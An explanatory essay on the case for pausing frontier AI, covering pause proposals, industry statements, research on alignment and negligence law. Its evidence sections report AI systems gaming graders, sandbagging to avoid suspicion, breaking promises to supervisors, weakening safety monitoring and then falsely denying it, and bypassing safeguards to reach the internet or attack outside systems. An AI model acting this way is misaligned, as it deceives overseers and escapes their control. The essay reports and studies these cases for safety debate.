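# The Case for Pausing Frontier AI Development While Alignment Is Unsolved

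## What a pause would stop and who is asking for one

The case for pausing frontier AI is that companies should stop building more capable AI systems until there is a reliable way to make those systems do what people intend. Researchers and campaigners have argued this publicly since 2023. By the end of 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that would have to stop, had accepted much of the reasoning but still rejected a pause.

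A frontier model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Companies first pretrain a neural network, which is in effect a formula with a vast number of adjustable settings. The network guesses what comes next in an enormous body of text, and each wrong guess shifts the settings slightly. In further training, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and a scoring procedure reinforces whatever succeeded. Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, engineers find out what a model will do mostly by trying it.

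AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering training data and to speed up the arithmetic on their chips. Taken far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. Internal use can also go wrong in simpler ways. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). A law that applies only once a product goes on sale would come too late to prevent such an incident.

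Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. This is hard because people can check the work of a system weaker than themselves but may have no way to check a stronger one. Misuse is a separate problem, since a perfectly obedient model is still dangerous in the hands of a criminal. Alignment can be unsolved even when current models behave well, because safeguards that work now may stop working as the systems improve. Even Mowshowitz (2026), who considers Anthropic's best practice woefully inadequate, grants in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

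### Four different demands

People who say they want to "pause AI" may be asking for any of four things. In the strict sense, a pause would stop developers from building more capable frontier models until stated conditions are met. Models already on the market would remain available.

A slowdown, which AI companies call "pacing", is continued development at a deliberately reduced pace. In a post quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that progress will stay rapid but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be". Some critics think this misses the point. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, describes a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the only sane course is to stop. Slowing down does help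 a driver who can see a little way ahead, though, and the two sides disagree about how far ahead anyone can see.

A conditional prohibition of superintelligence would cover only AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive task. A developer could obey it while training increasingly capable models, so long as none crossed that threshold. The threshold is hard to apply because developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it.

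A single company can also halt without anyone else's consent, but this gives the world little extra time because competitors carry on. OpenAI's September delay was a limited version of such a halt, and so is Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027.

News reports confuse calling for a pause with describing what one would require. CNA's headline is *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), but the summary beneath it reads more like a list of conditions than a call. In it, Anthropic explains that a real pause would require several major companies in several countries, above all the US and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

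### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 statements

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made the idea famous. It appeared in March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and should cover every key actor, and that governments should impose it if the labs would not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

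Nine days later the Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risk, answered its critics. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff proposed to measure a model's power by the total computation that went into training it, so that the pause could apply above some threshold. They admitted that the wider reforms they wanted would take longer than six months. They also dismissed the worry that other countries would catch up, on the ground that six months was too short for that. These two answers sit badly together: a pause brief enough to be safe from rivals was, on the Institute's own account, too brief for the work that would justify it. (The Institute hoped it would at least build political will.)

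No such pause happened. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that six months was far too short and that the halt should be indefinite. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

In October 2025 the Institute changed its target to superintelligence. Its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which Hardin reproduces in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Some 134,000 people have signed, including Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is now before Congress. Stuart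 Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says the proposal is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, but a requirement for adequate safety measures. That description fits the scientific condition well enough, but not the public one, under which superintelligence could be demonstrably safe and still unlawful because people did not want it.

The Institute published a poll alongside the statement, in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure that seems to include everyone who didn't endorse the status quo, even the undecided. The 64% figure is safer to cite, though it also comes from an advocate's own poll.

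In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automating AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not say when those tools should be used. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added that the plan works only if countries act together and that a bad implementation could make things worse. Huo noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) that demonstrators in San Francisco marched that same month under a blunter name, "Stop the AI Race".

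Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called in November for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would be exempt. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more reliable, closing the loopholes that let users get around safeguards, and helping to patch critical infrastructure. Hendrycks had once favoured narrow technical rules, but said that the companies had blocked them for years, which left "a more blunt intervention". The pause would have no end date, and if it also had no conditions for lifting it, it would be hard to tell from a ban.

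### Amodei's position: slow down, but do not pause

Of the people who would have to obey a pause, Amodei has argued most fully against one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, nevertheless gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was slight, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could do catastrophic harm, and that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked machines.

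That essay proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators get employee-level access at each frontier company. Second, companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei insisted that none of this means "halting model training or technical progress".

In the same essay, Amodei says he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 a "gold mine" and thinks an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the risk. Pause advocates could use the same reasoning to argue for taking even more time.

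In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make the technology safe, adding that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that last belief. Instead of a pause, the essay proposed laws on testing, outside evaluation and the pace of development, including a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one.

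Six days later Amodei's position had shifted, or at least become clearer. Amodei wrote in a post, quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that both should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that Amodei thought the chances of such a pause were "very low" but worth trying for, and that it could give researchers at least another year or two for safety work. A pause that is right whenever China joins can hardly be undesirable in itself, so rivalry is probably the most important of the three reasons. If China joined, neither the delayed benefits nor the confidence that AI can be built safely would be enough to make Amodei refuse. The concession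 is more persuasive because Amodei sells frontier models and has an obvious interest in not pausing.

### The argument in five premises

Set out step by step, the case for a pause runs as follows.

1. More capable frontier models could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
2. Nobody can yet show that they will not.
3. The danger grows as the models become more capable.
4. Time would help: work done during a halt would reduce the danger.
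5. A halt is achievable at an acceptable cost.

Therefore developers should stop building more capable frontier models until somebody can show that it is safe to go on.

Because of premise 3, the argument supports stopping the next models while leaving today's on sale. Without premise 4, it would support either a permanent ban or no restriction at all. The premises are mostly descriptive, but the conclusion is a recommendation, so the argument still needs a rule for how much risk a company may impose on other people and who has to prove what. Negligence law, strict liability and the precautionary principle each offer a different rule.

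Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun dispute premise 1. They argue that a superintelligent machine would have no intrinsic desire to preserve itself, and so no motive to resist the people in charge of it. Timnit Gebru and other critics of the 2023 letter objected instead that science-fiction scenarios draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. Their objection is about priorities, so premise 1 could be true even if they are right.

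One objection to premise 2 is Amodei's claim that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Even if true, the claim falls short of what premise 2 demands, because it doesn't show that the risk is small, only that careful people could make it so. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects the current state of the science of risk assessment to lead to contested judgement calls about which models to block. That supports premise 2, but it also creates a problem for advocates of a pause, since somebody would have to use the same science to decide when to end it.

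One reply to premise 3 is that capability also helps the defence. Amodei expects well-built systems to be among the best tools against badly built ones. Researchers also learned more about alignment as the models grew stronger, so a pause called too early would have prevented that learning.

The old objection to premise 4 was that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. In 2026 the dispute is more about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Premise 5 becomes harder to defend the more time alignment needs.

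Premise 5 draws the most criticism. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and anyone who agrees must count the patients who would die because of a delay. ABC News reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has objected even to a coordinated slowdown. By Constantin's account, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, told the panel on which Hendrycks spoke that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Another objection is that China might not stop. Lifland's answer is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show the Chinese government that the US is serious, and then to try very hard for a deal. If China proves determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This plan doesn't require knowing beforehand whether a global halt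 is achievable, because the attempt would show whether it is, though trying could use up part of the American lead.

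## Establishing how large the danger is

The argument's first two premises are that more capable AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe and that nobody can yet show it won't. The second depends on whether alignment is unsolved, and researchers can learn a good deal about that from experiments. No experiment can safely measure how likely a catastrophe is, so the evidence about its likelihood consists mostly of people's estimates. People can easily mistake the stronger evidence about alignment for evidence that a catastrophe is likely, which would make them too confident about the size of the danger.

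### What "solved" would have to mean

To solve alignment, developers would need a training method that keeps working on systems more capable than any they have tried it on, and a way to find out if it has failed before much depends on the result. The systems could still make mistakes.

Testing can only partly establish how large the danger is, and one reason is the number of trials it takes. If a model gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean trials are enough to show a rate below 1%, but showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. A model that failed once in a million requests would still fail about ten times a day if it answered ten million requests a day.

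The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the model will meet later. That assumption may be wrong if the next model can do things no tested model could, or if people can no longer check its work. It is certainly wrong if the model can recognise a test and behaves differently in one.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

Training uses an automated scoring procedure called a grader. A model that has learned to do what its developers want will act just like one that has learned to do whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found a way to tell the two apart. They changed what a model had learned about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed to match.

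Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on this information, so imitation could not explain how the copies later behaved. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by using a certain editing tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

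The late-training version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the early-training version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap also widened in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports. The researchers also tested purely stylistic choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tasks, the later versions were more likely to follow the grader's supposed preference over that of users or management.

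The 9% is in some ways more troubling, because a supervisor who had seen only the tests in which the grader supposedly rewarded honesty would have judged the late version more honest.

The study is limited to one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions it examined were not the ones OpenAI released. On two of the four main coding tests the rise was small or uncertain, and the researchers don't know why. But they also cite signs of the same thing in newer models. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview describes the model gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitting a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the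 model had written nothing about grading.

The usual way to correct a model's bad habit is to train it on more varied cases. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work here, because a model that is good at guessing what the grader rewards will also score well on the new cases, leaving nothing for the training to correct. This is the best reason to doubt that good test results will carry over to more capable systems, since a model's score becomes less informative as the model gets better at working out what the test measures. So far, though, the experimental evidence for the upward trend comes from a single training run.

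### Letting AI do the repairs

More encouraging evidence comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and falling for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The agents tried to fix these failures in small public models with two to seven billion parameters (adjustable settings).

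For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, they still worked when an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

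For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Together they worked on seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea on each after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

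One smaller trial in the same paper is more relevant to a pause because a weaker model worked on aligning a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. If each generation could do this for the next, developers would have much less need to stop. But the trial tested only one small increase in capability, the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same audit used to measure its success.

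All of this depends on having a score to improve. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after days of continuous work, which makes experiments on them slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Their worry is useful support for the premise that danger grows with capability, because they are hopeful about automating the work.

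Some of the agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they produced, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping to get a higher score by luck, but in eight it had tried to get the reviewer to approve a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods are in the reported results. The agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low figure is weak evidence of what the monitor would catch if they were.

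Honest error may be a harder problem than cheating. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe a research programme that produces convincing work containing mistakes that neither people nor AI reviewers notice. Researchers would then believe they had found a solution when they hadn't, which is worse than knowing they had failed to find one. A government relying on them might lift a pause as a result.

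AI reviewers do not yet offer much protection against this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had a firm preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents' abilities. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank them.

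Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. They reached that figure after the researchers had discussed their disagreements, and after discarding weakly held preferences and pairs with similar scores. Before the discussion, agreement was 53%. People who disagree this much about which research is promising will probably also disagree about whether it has succeeded.

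### Whether networks can be inspected and corrected

Amodei claims that the right choices can make the risk very small. He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

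Other optimists, including the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope in 2023, point out that developers can examine and change a neural network in ways that are impossible with an animal or a person. They can record every number in the network as it runs, replay the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed, and edit the internals directly. People live and work safely with dogs and colleagues without being able to do any of this. The o3 experiment is an example of such control, since no employer could make two copies of an employee and tell them opposite things about what the boss rewards.

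Researchers can record these numbers but still have to work out what they mean, which is the aim of the field of interpretability. For years, the field's standard view was that a network's individual neurons, its basic computing units, jumble unrelated concepts together. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the jumble came mostly from ordinary, fixable faults. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image network. After routine design improvements, with the size and training data unchanged, they could easily interpret 99 to 100% of them. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the wider claim a working hypothesis. If it holds up, inspection will be much easier than most of the field expected.

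Methods for correcting models have further to go. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as specially trained tools, and could help an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. But most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, which a developer could easily mistake for success.

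The teams with the best access to frontier models have scaled back their interpretability goals. At Google DeepMind, Nanda, Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where they could measure progress. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026. Translating a model's internal activity into words is going better than fully explaining its mechanisms, which has proved difficult. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

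The simplest way to catch a model misbehaving has been to read the reasoning it writes down as it works. This method is getting weaker before its replacement is ready, so the need for the replacement is growing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

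This means that one of the three things control is supposed to depend on, the ability to see what a model is doing inside, is only partly in place. It does not refute Amodei. Advocates of a pause also think the risk can be reduced, but they doubt that developers can do it fast enough without stopping.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

Three groups of incidents bear on whether companies can control the systems they already have. In the most serious, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack helped persuade Amodei, the head of a rival company, to call for a slowdown. He writes that the agents acted as "a fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success, but his vivid description doesn't establish what caused the behaviour.

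Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing.

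OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Later that month it described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

These cases are good evidence about how well companies can control their agents. Leading companies had strong commercial reasons to avoid embarrassment, yet they repeatedly failed to keep their agents within the tasks they had set. In Anthropic's tests, an ordinary configuration mistake put real systems at risk. A company that can't explain why an agent disabled its monitoring can't credibly promise that a more capable agent won't do the same.

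These incidents are poor evidence about extinction. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the Claude models were attacking computers because that was the exercise. For a comparable failure to kill everyone, the agents would have to be far more capable, keep going while people tried to stop them, and find some means of killing on that scale. Amodei addresses part of this gap by imagining a swarm that is more capable but equally misaligned. Whether misalignment would stay the same as abilities grow is in dispute. The o3 results suggest that some kinds get worse with more training, and the work on automated repair suggests that known kinds can be reduced.

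No one can calculate a failure rate from the 19 cases either, because that would require knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and what share of the failures OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. The number of reported cases also increases with how hard a company looks for them.

### What researchers estimate

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the best-known survey of expert opinion, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They received responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they contacted. Different groups received different versions of the question about catastrophe, but all three versions asked for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by the human species.

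| What the question specified | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

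The median probability in the second row, for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI, is twice the median for a catastrophe from AI by any route, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine, which suggests that many respondents were not reporting a figure they had worked out beforehand. The low response rate could have pushed the results in either direction, and publishing papers on machine learning doesn't make anyone good at forecasting extinction. People who cite the survey also tend to omit the words about loss of power, though the percentages would include a world in which humans survive under the control of machines.

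Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a more recent survey on policy, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This is evidence that the worry has spread well beyond campaigners. It doesn't show majority support for a pause, because "slowing or stopping" covers both Amodei's position and a complete halt. It also gives no probability, and two people who agree that AI should slow down may put the danger at 2% and at 40%.

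Individual warnings have grown sharper. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). The word "could" leaves it unclear whether the 10% is the chance that AI will kill everyone or only the chance that it will be able to. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential early paper on AI safety with Amodei, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His warning is serious, but it gives no probability that a court or legislature could use in a calculation.

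### A range of probabilities

Informed people can reach very different estimates of the danger through fairly ordinary disagreements. Suppose that catastrophe requires four conditions: developers build AI capable of causing it, the AI is dangerously misaligned, safeguards fail to stop it, and the damage is permanent. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and each is the chance that one condition holds, given that the earlier ones do.

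| | Worried observer | Relaxed observer |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build sufficiently capable AI | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| It is dangerously misaligned | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The damage is permanent | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of catastrophe | about 11% | 0.2% |

The second observer is only moderately more optimistic about any single step, but the totals differ by a factor of more than fifty. The evidence in this section bears mainly on the second and third rows, and it is consistent with a wide range of estimates for both.

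Calculations of this kind go wrong when people multiply the failure rates of safeguards as if they were independent. If tests miss one dangerous model in ten and monitoring also misses one in ten, only one in a hundred would escape both if the failures were independent. But a model that has learned to recognise when it is being checked might evade both in the same way, and then the figure could be as high as one in ten.

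A range from about 1% to about 20% covers most of the probabilities a decision-maker could reasonably assign to a permanent catastrophe of the kind the 2023 survey described. The upper end is close to the highest of the survey's means. The lower end is for someone who largely accepts the optimists' argument but allows that it could be wrong. The range is not a confidence interval, and some well-informed people give estimates above or below it.

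Nobody has established a single figure within that range, and more surveys are unlikely to produce one. There are no recorded past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The published estimates use different time limits and definitions of catastrophe, and the 2023 answers changed with the wording of the question. Amodei's point about choices also applies, because the probability depends partly on what companies and governments do, including whether they pause. Even an agreed total would not settle whether a pause is worthwhile. If the risk were 10% without a pause and 8% with one, the benefit of pausing would be a reduction of two percentage points, which is harder to estimate than the total risk.

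## Testing the decision to build against the negligence standard

Negligence is legal fault for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In the argument for a pause, the precaution at issue is waiting to build. A court would need to know how much waiting would have reduced the danger and how burdensome it would have been, but could find negligence without first settling how dangerous AI is overall.

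### What the injured person has to prove

In the United States, negligence is mostly state law that judges have made case by case. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists the usual elements as duty, breach, causation and injury. The injured person must show that each is more likely true than not.

A duty of care is rarely hard to establish. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes one to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers, so frontier developers already have this duty without any new statute. But judges sometimes rule that nobody owes a duty in a whole class of cases, and then a claim fails before a jury hears it.

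Breach means taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the defendant's position. The test is objective, so sincere ignorance of a risk doesn't excuse a developer who should have known about it.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that it was not so remote or unforeseeable that blaming the defendant would be unfair. The claimant only has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so Choi finds it unpersuasive for a developer to argue that nobody could have predicted what its model did.

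The last element is an actual injury. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but can't be sued for negligence. A suit over an irreversible catastrophe could therefore begin only after the catastrophe, and only if someone survived to bring it. Before then, the standard is useful mainly to people deciding whether to go ahead, such as a board that wants to know whether a court would later call its decision careless.

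### Putting a price on six months

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944, a tug crew moving barges in New York harbour accidentally set the *Anna C* adrift, and it sank. The owner employed a bargee to look after the barge, but he had gone ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless.

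Hand named three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving the barge unattended was careless if B was less than P multiplied by L. He put no figures on them, but reasoned that the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and that keeping a man aboard during working hours was not much to ask.

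Few precautions remove a danger altogether, so P should be the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting six months before training the next model would cost $10 billion and cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm by two percentage points. Two per cent of $1 trillion is $20 billion, twice the cost of waiting, so going ahead is a breach. The break-even point is a reduction of one percentage point. If waiting would cut the chance by only half a point, it is worth $5 billion and going ahead is not a breach.

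The total risk is only a ceiling on the benefit of waiting, though people often mistake it for the benefit itself. If the total risk is 1%, no delay can remove more than one percentage point, so on these figures going ahead could never be a breach. If it is 20%, the delay's benefit would outweigh its burden as long as it removed more than a twentieth of the risk. A decision-maker could reasonably put the risk of a permanent catastrophe anywhere from 1% to 20%, and if the same range applied here, whether going ahead is a breach would remain open.

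The burden is also disputed. The $10 billion might be only the company's own loss, or it might include what the public loses when useful AI arrives later. Suppose the public would lose another $15 billion.

| Cut in the chance of a $1 trillion harm | Value of waiting | If only the company's $10 billion counts | If the public's $15 billion counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | $30 billion | Breach | Breach |
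| 2 points | $20 billion | Breach | No breach |
| 0.5 points | $5 billion | No breach | No breach |

The public's losses probably count. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), treats counting them as one of the main attractions of negligence. A model that can find security flaws may help some criminals but help the people who defend computer networks even more, and a court that ignored the defenders would discourage a release that made the public safer. He cites *Matthews v. Ashland Chemical*, a 1983 federal appeals decision in which the judges quoted a test that weighs the risk against the social utility of the defendant's conduct. If the public's lost benefits count, however, they should count only to the extent that a six-month delay would lose them, because a cure that arrives six months late still helps everyone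 who falls ill afterwards.

The formula is most useful for harms that are very large but still have a plausible price, and it works less well as the harm grows beyond that. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so $1 trillion corresponds to about 100,000 deaths. At that rate, the deaths of all eight billion people come to $80,000 trillion, and a $10 billion delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in eight million. No expert could tell a reduction that small from zero. A developer could just as easily claim that waiting would raise the risk by one in eight million, perhaps by letting a less careful company get ahead, and nobody could disprove that either.

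In practice, a jury might never see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Jurors who heard that a company had estimated a serious chance of mass death and gone ahead to save $10 billion might refuse to weigh the savings against the risk.

### When the whole industry does the same

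Every frontier developer builds new models, so a defendant could point out that it did what all its competitors do. Hand dealt with this defence in *The T.J. Hooper*, fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Their radio receivers weren't working, so the crews missed the weather reports that would have sent them into port. Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with receivers, and the defendants argued that they had followed the general custom.

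Hand rejected the argument. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that a whole trade may have lagged behind, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Judges still rely on that line, and Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* lists later cases that quote it, including one about a derailed train and another about a temperature-controlled cargo. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) apply the rule to frontier AI and argue that voluntary safety standards already have some legal force, because a court can treat them as evidence of reasonable practice even if most companies ignore them.

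The case gives advocates of a pause only limited support. A radio receiver was cheap, fairly reliable and on sale. Nobody sells a method of aligning a system more capable than its makers, and Choi doesn't think a court would expect developers to adopt cutting-edge research that few people have tried. But any company can wait without inventing anything, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic put off training runs for safety reasons. A claimant could use those delays to show that the precaution was practical, much as the cargo owners used the one company that supplied radios. However, both companies chose short delays, which are weak evidence that a halt of several years would be reasonable.

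Choi also describes a rule that would restore the defence of custom. Courts generally judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, partly because its members disagree about best practice, and Choi thinks this may suit AI better than a single standard of reasonableness. A developer would then be liable only for departing from an established practice or for doing something obviously unacceptable. Because building the next model is the established practice, a court applying this rule would have great difficulty finding that all the developers should have stopped.

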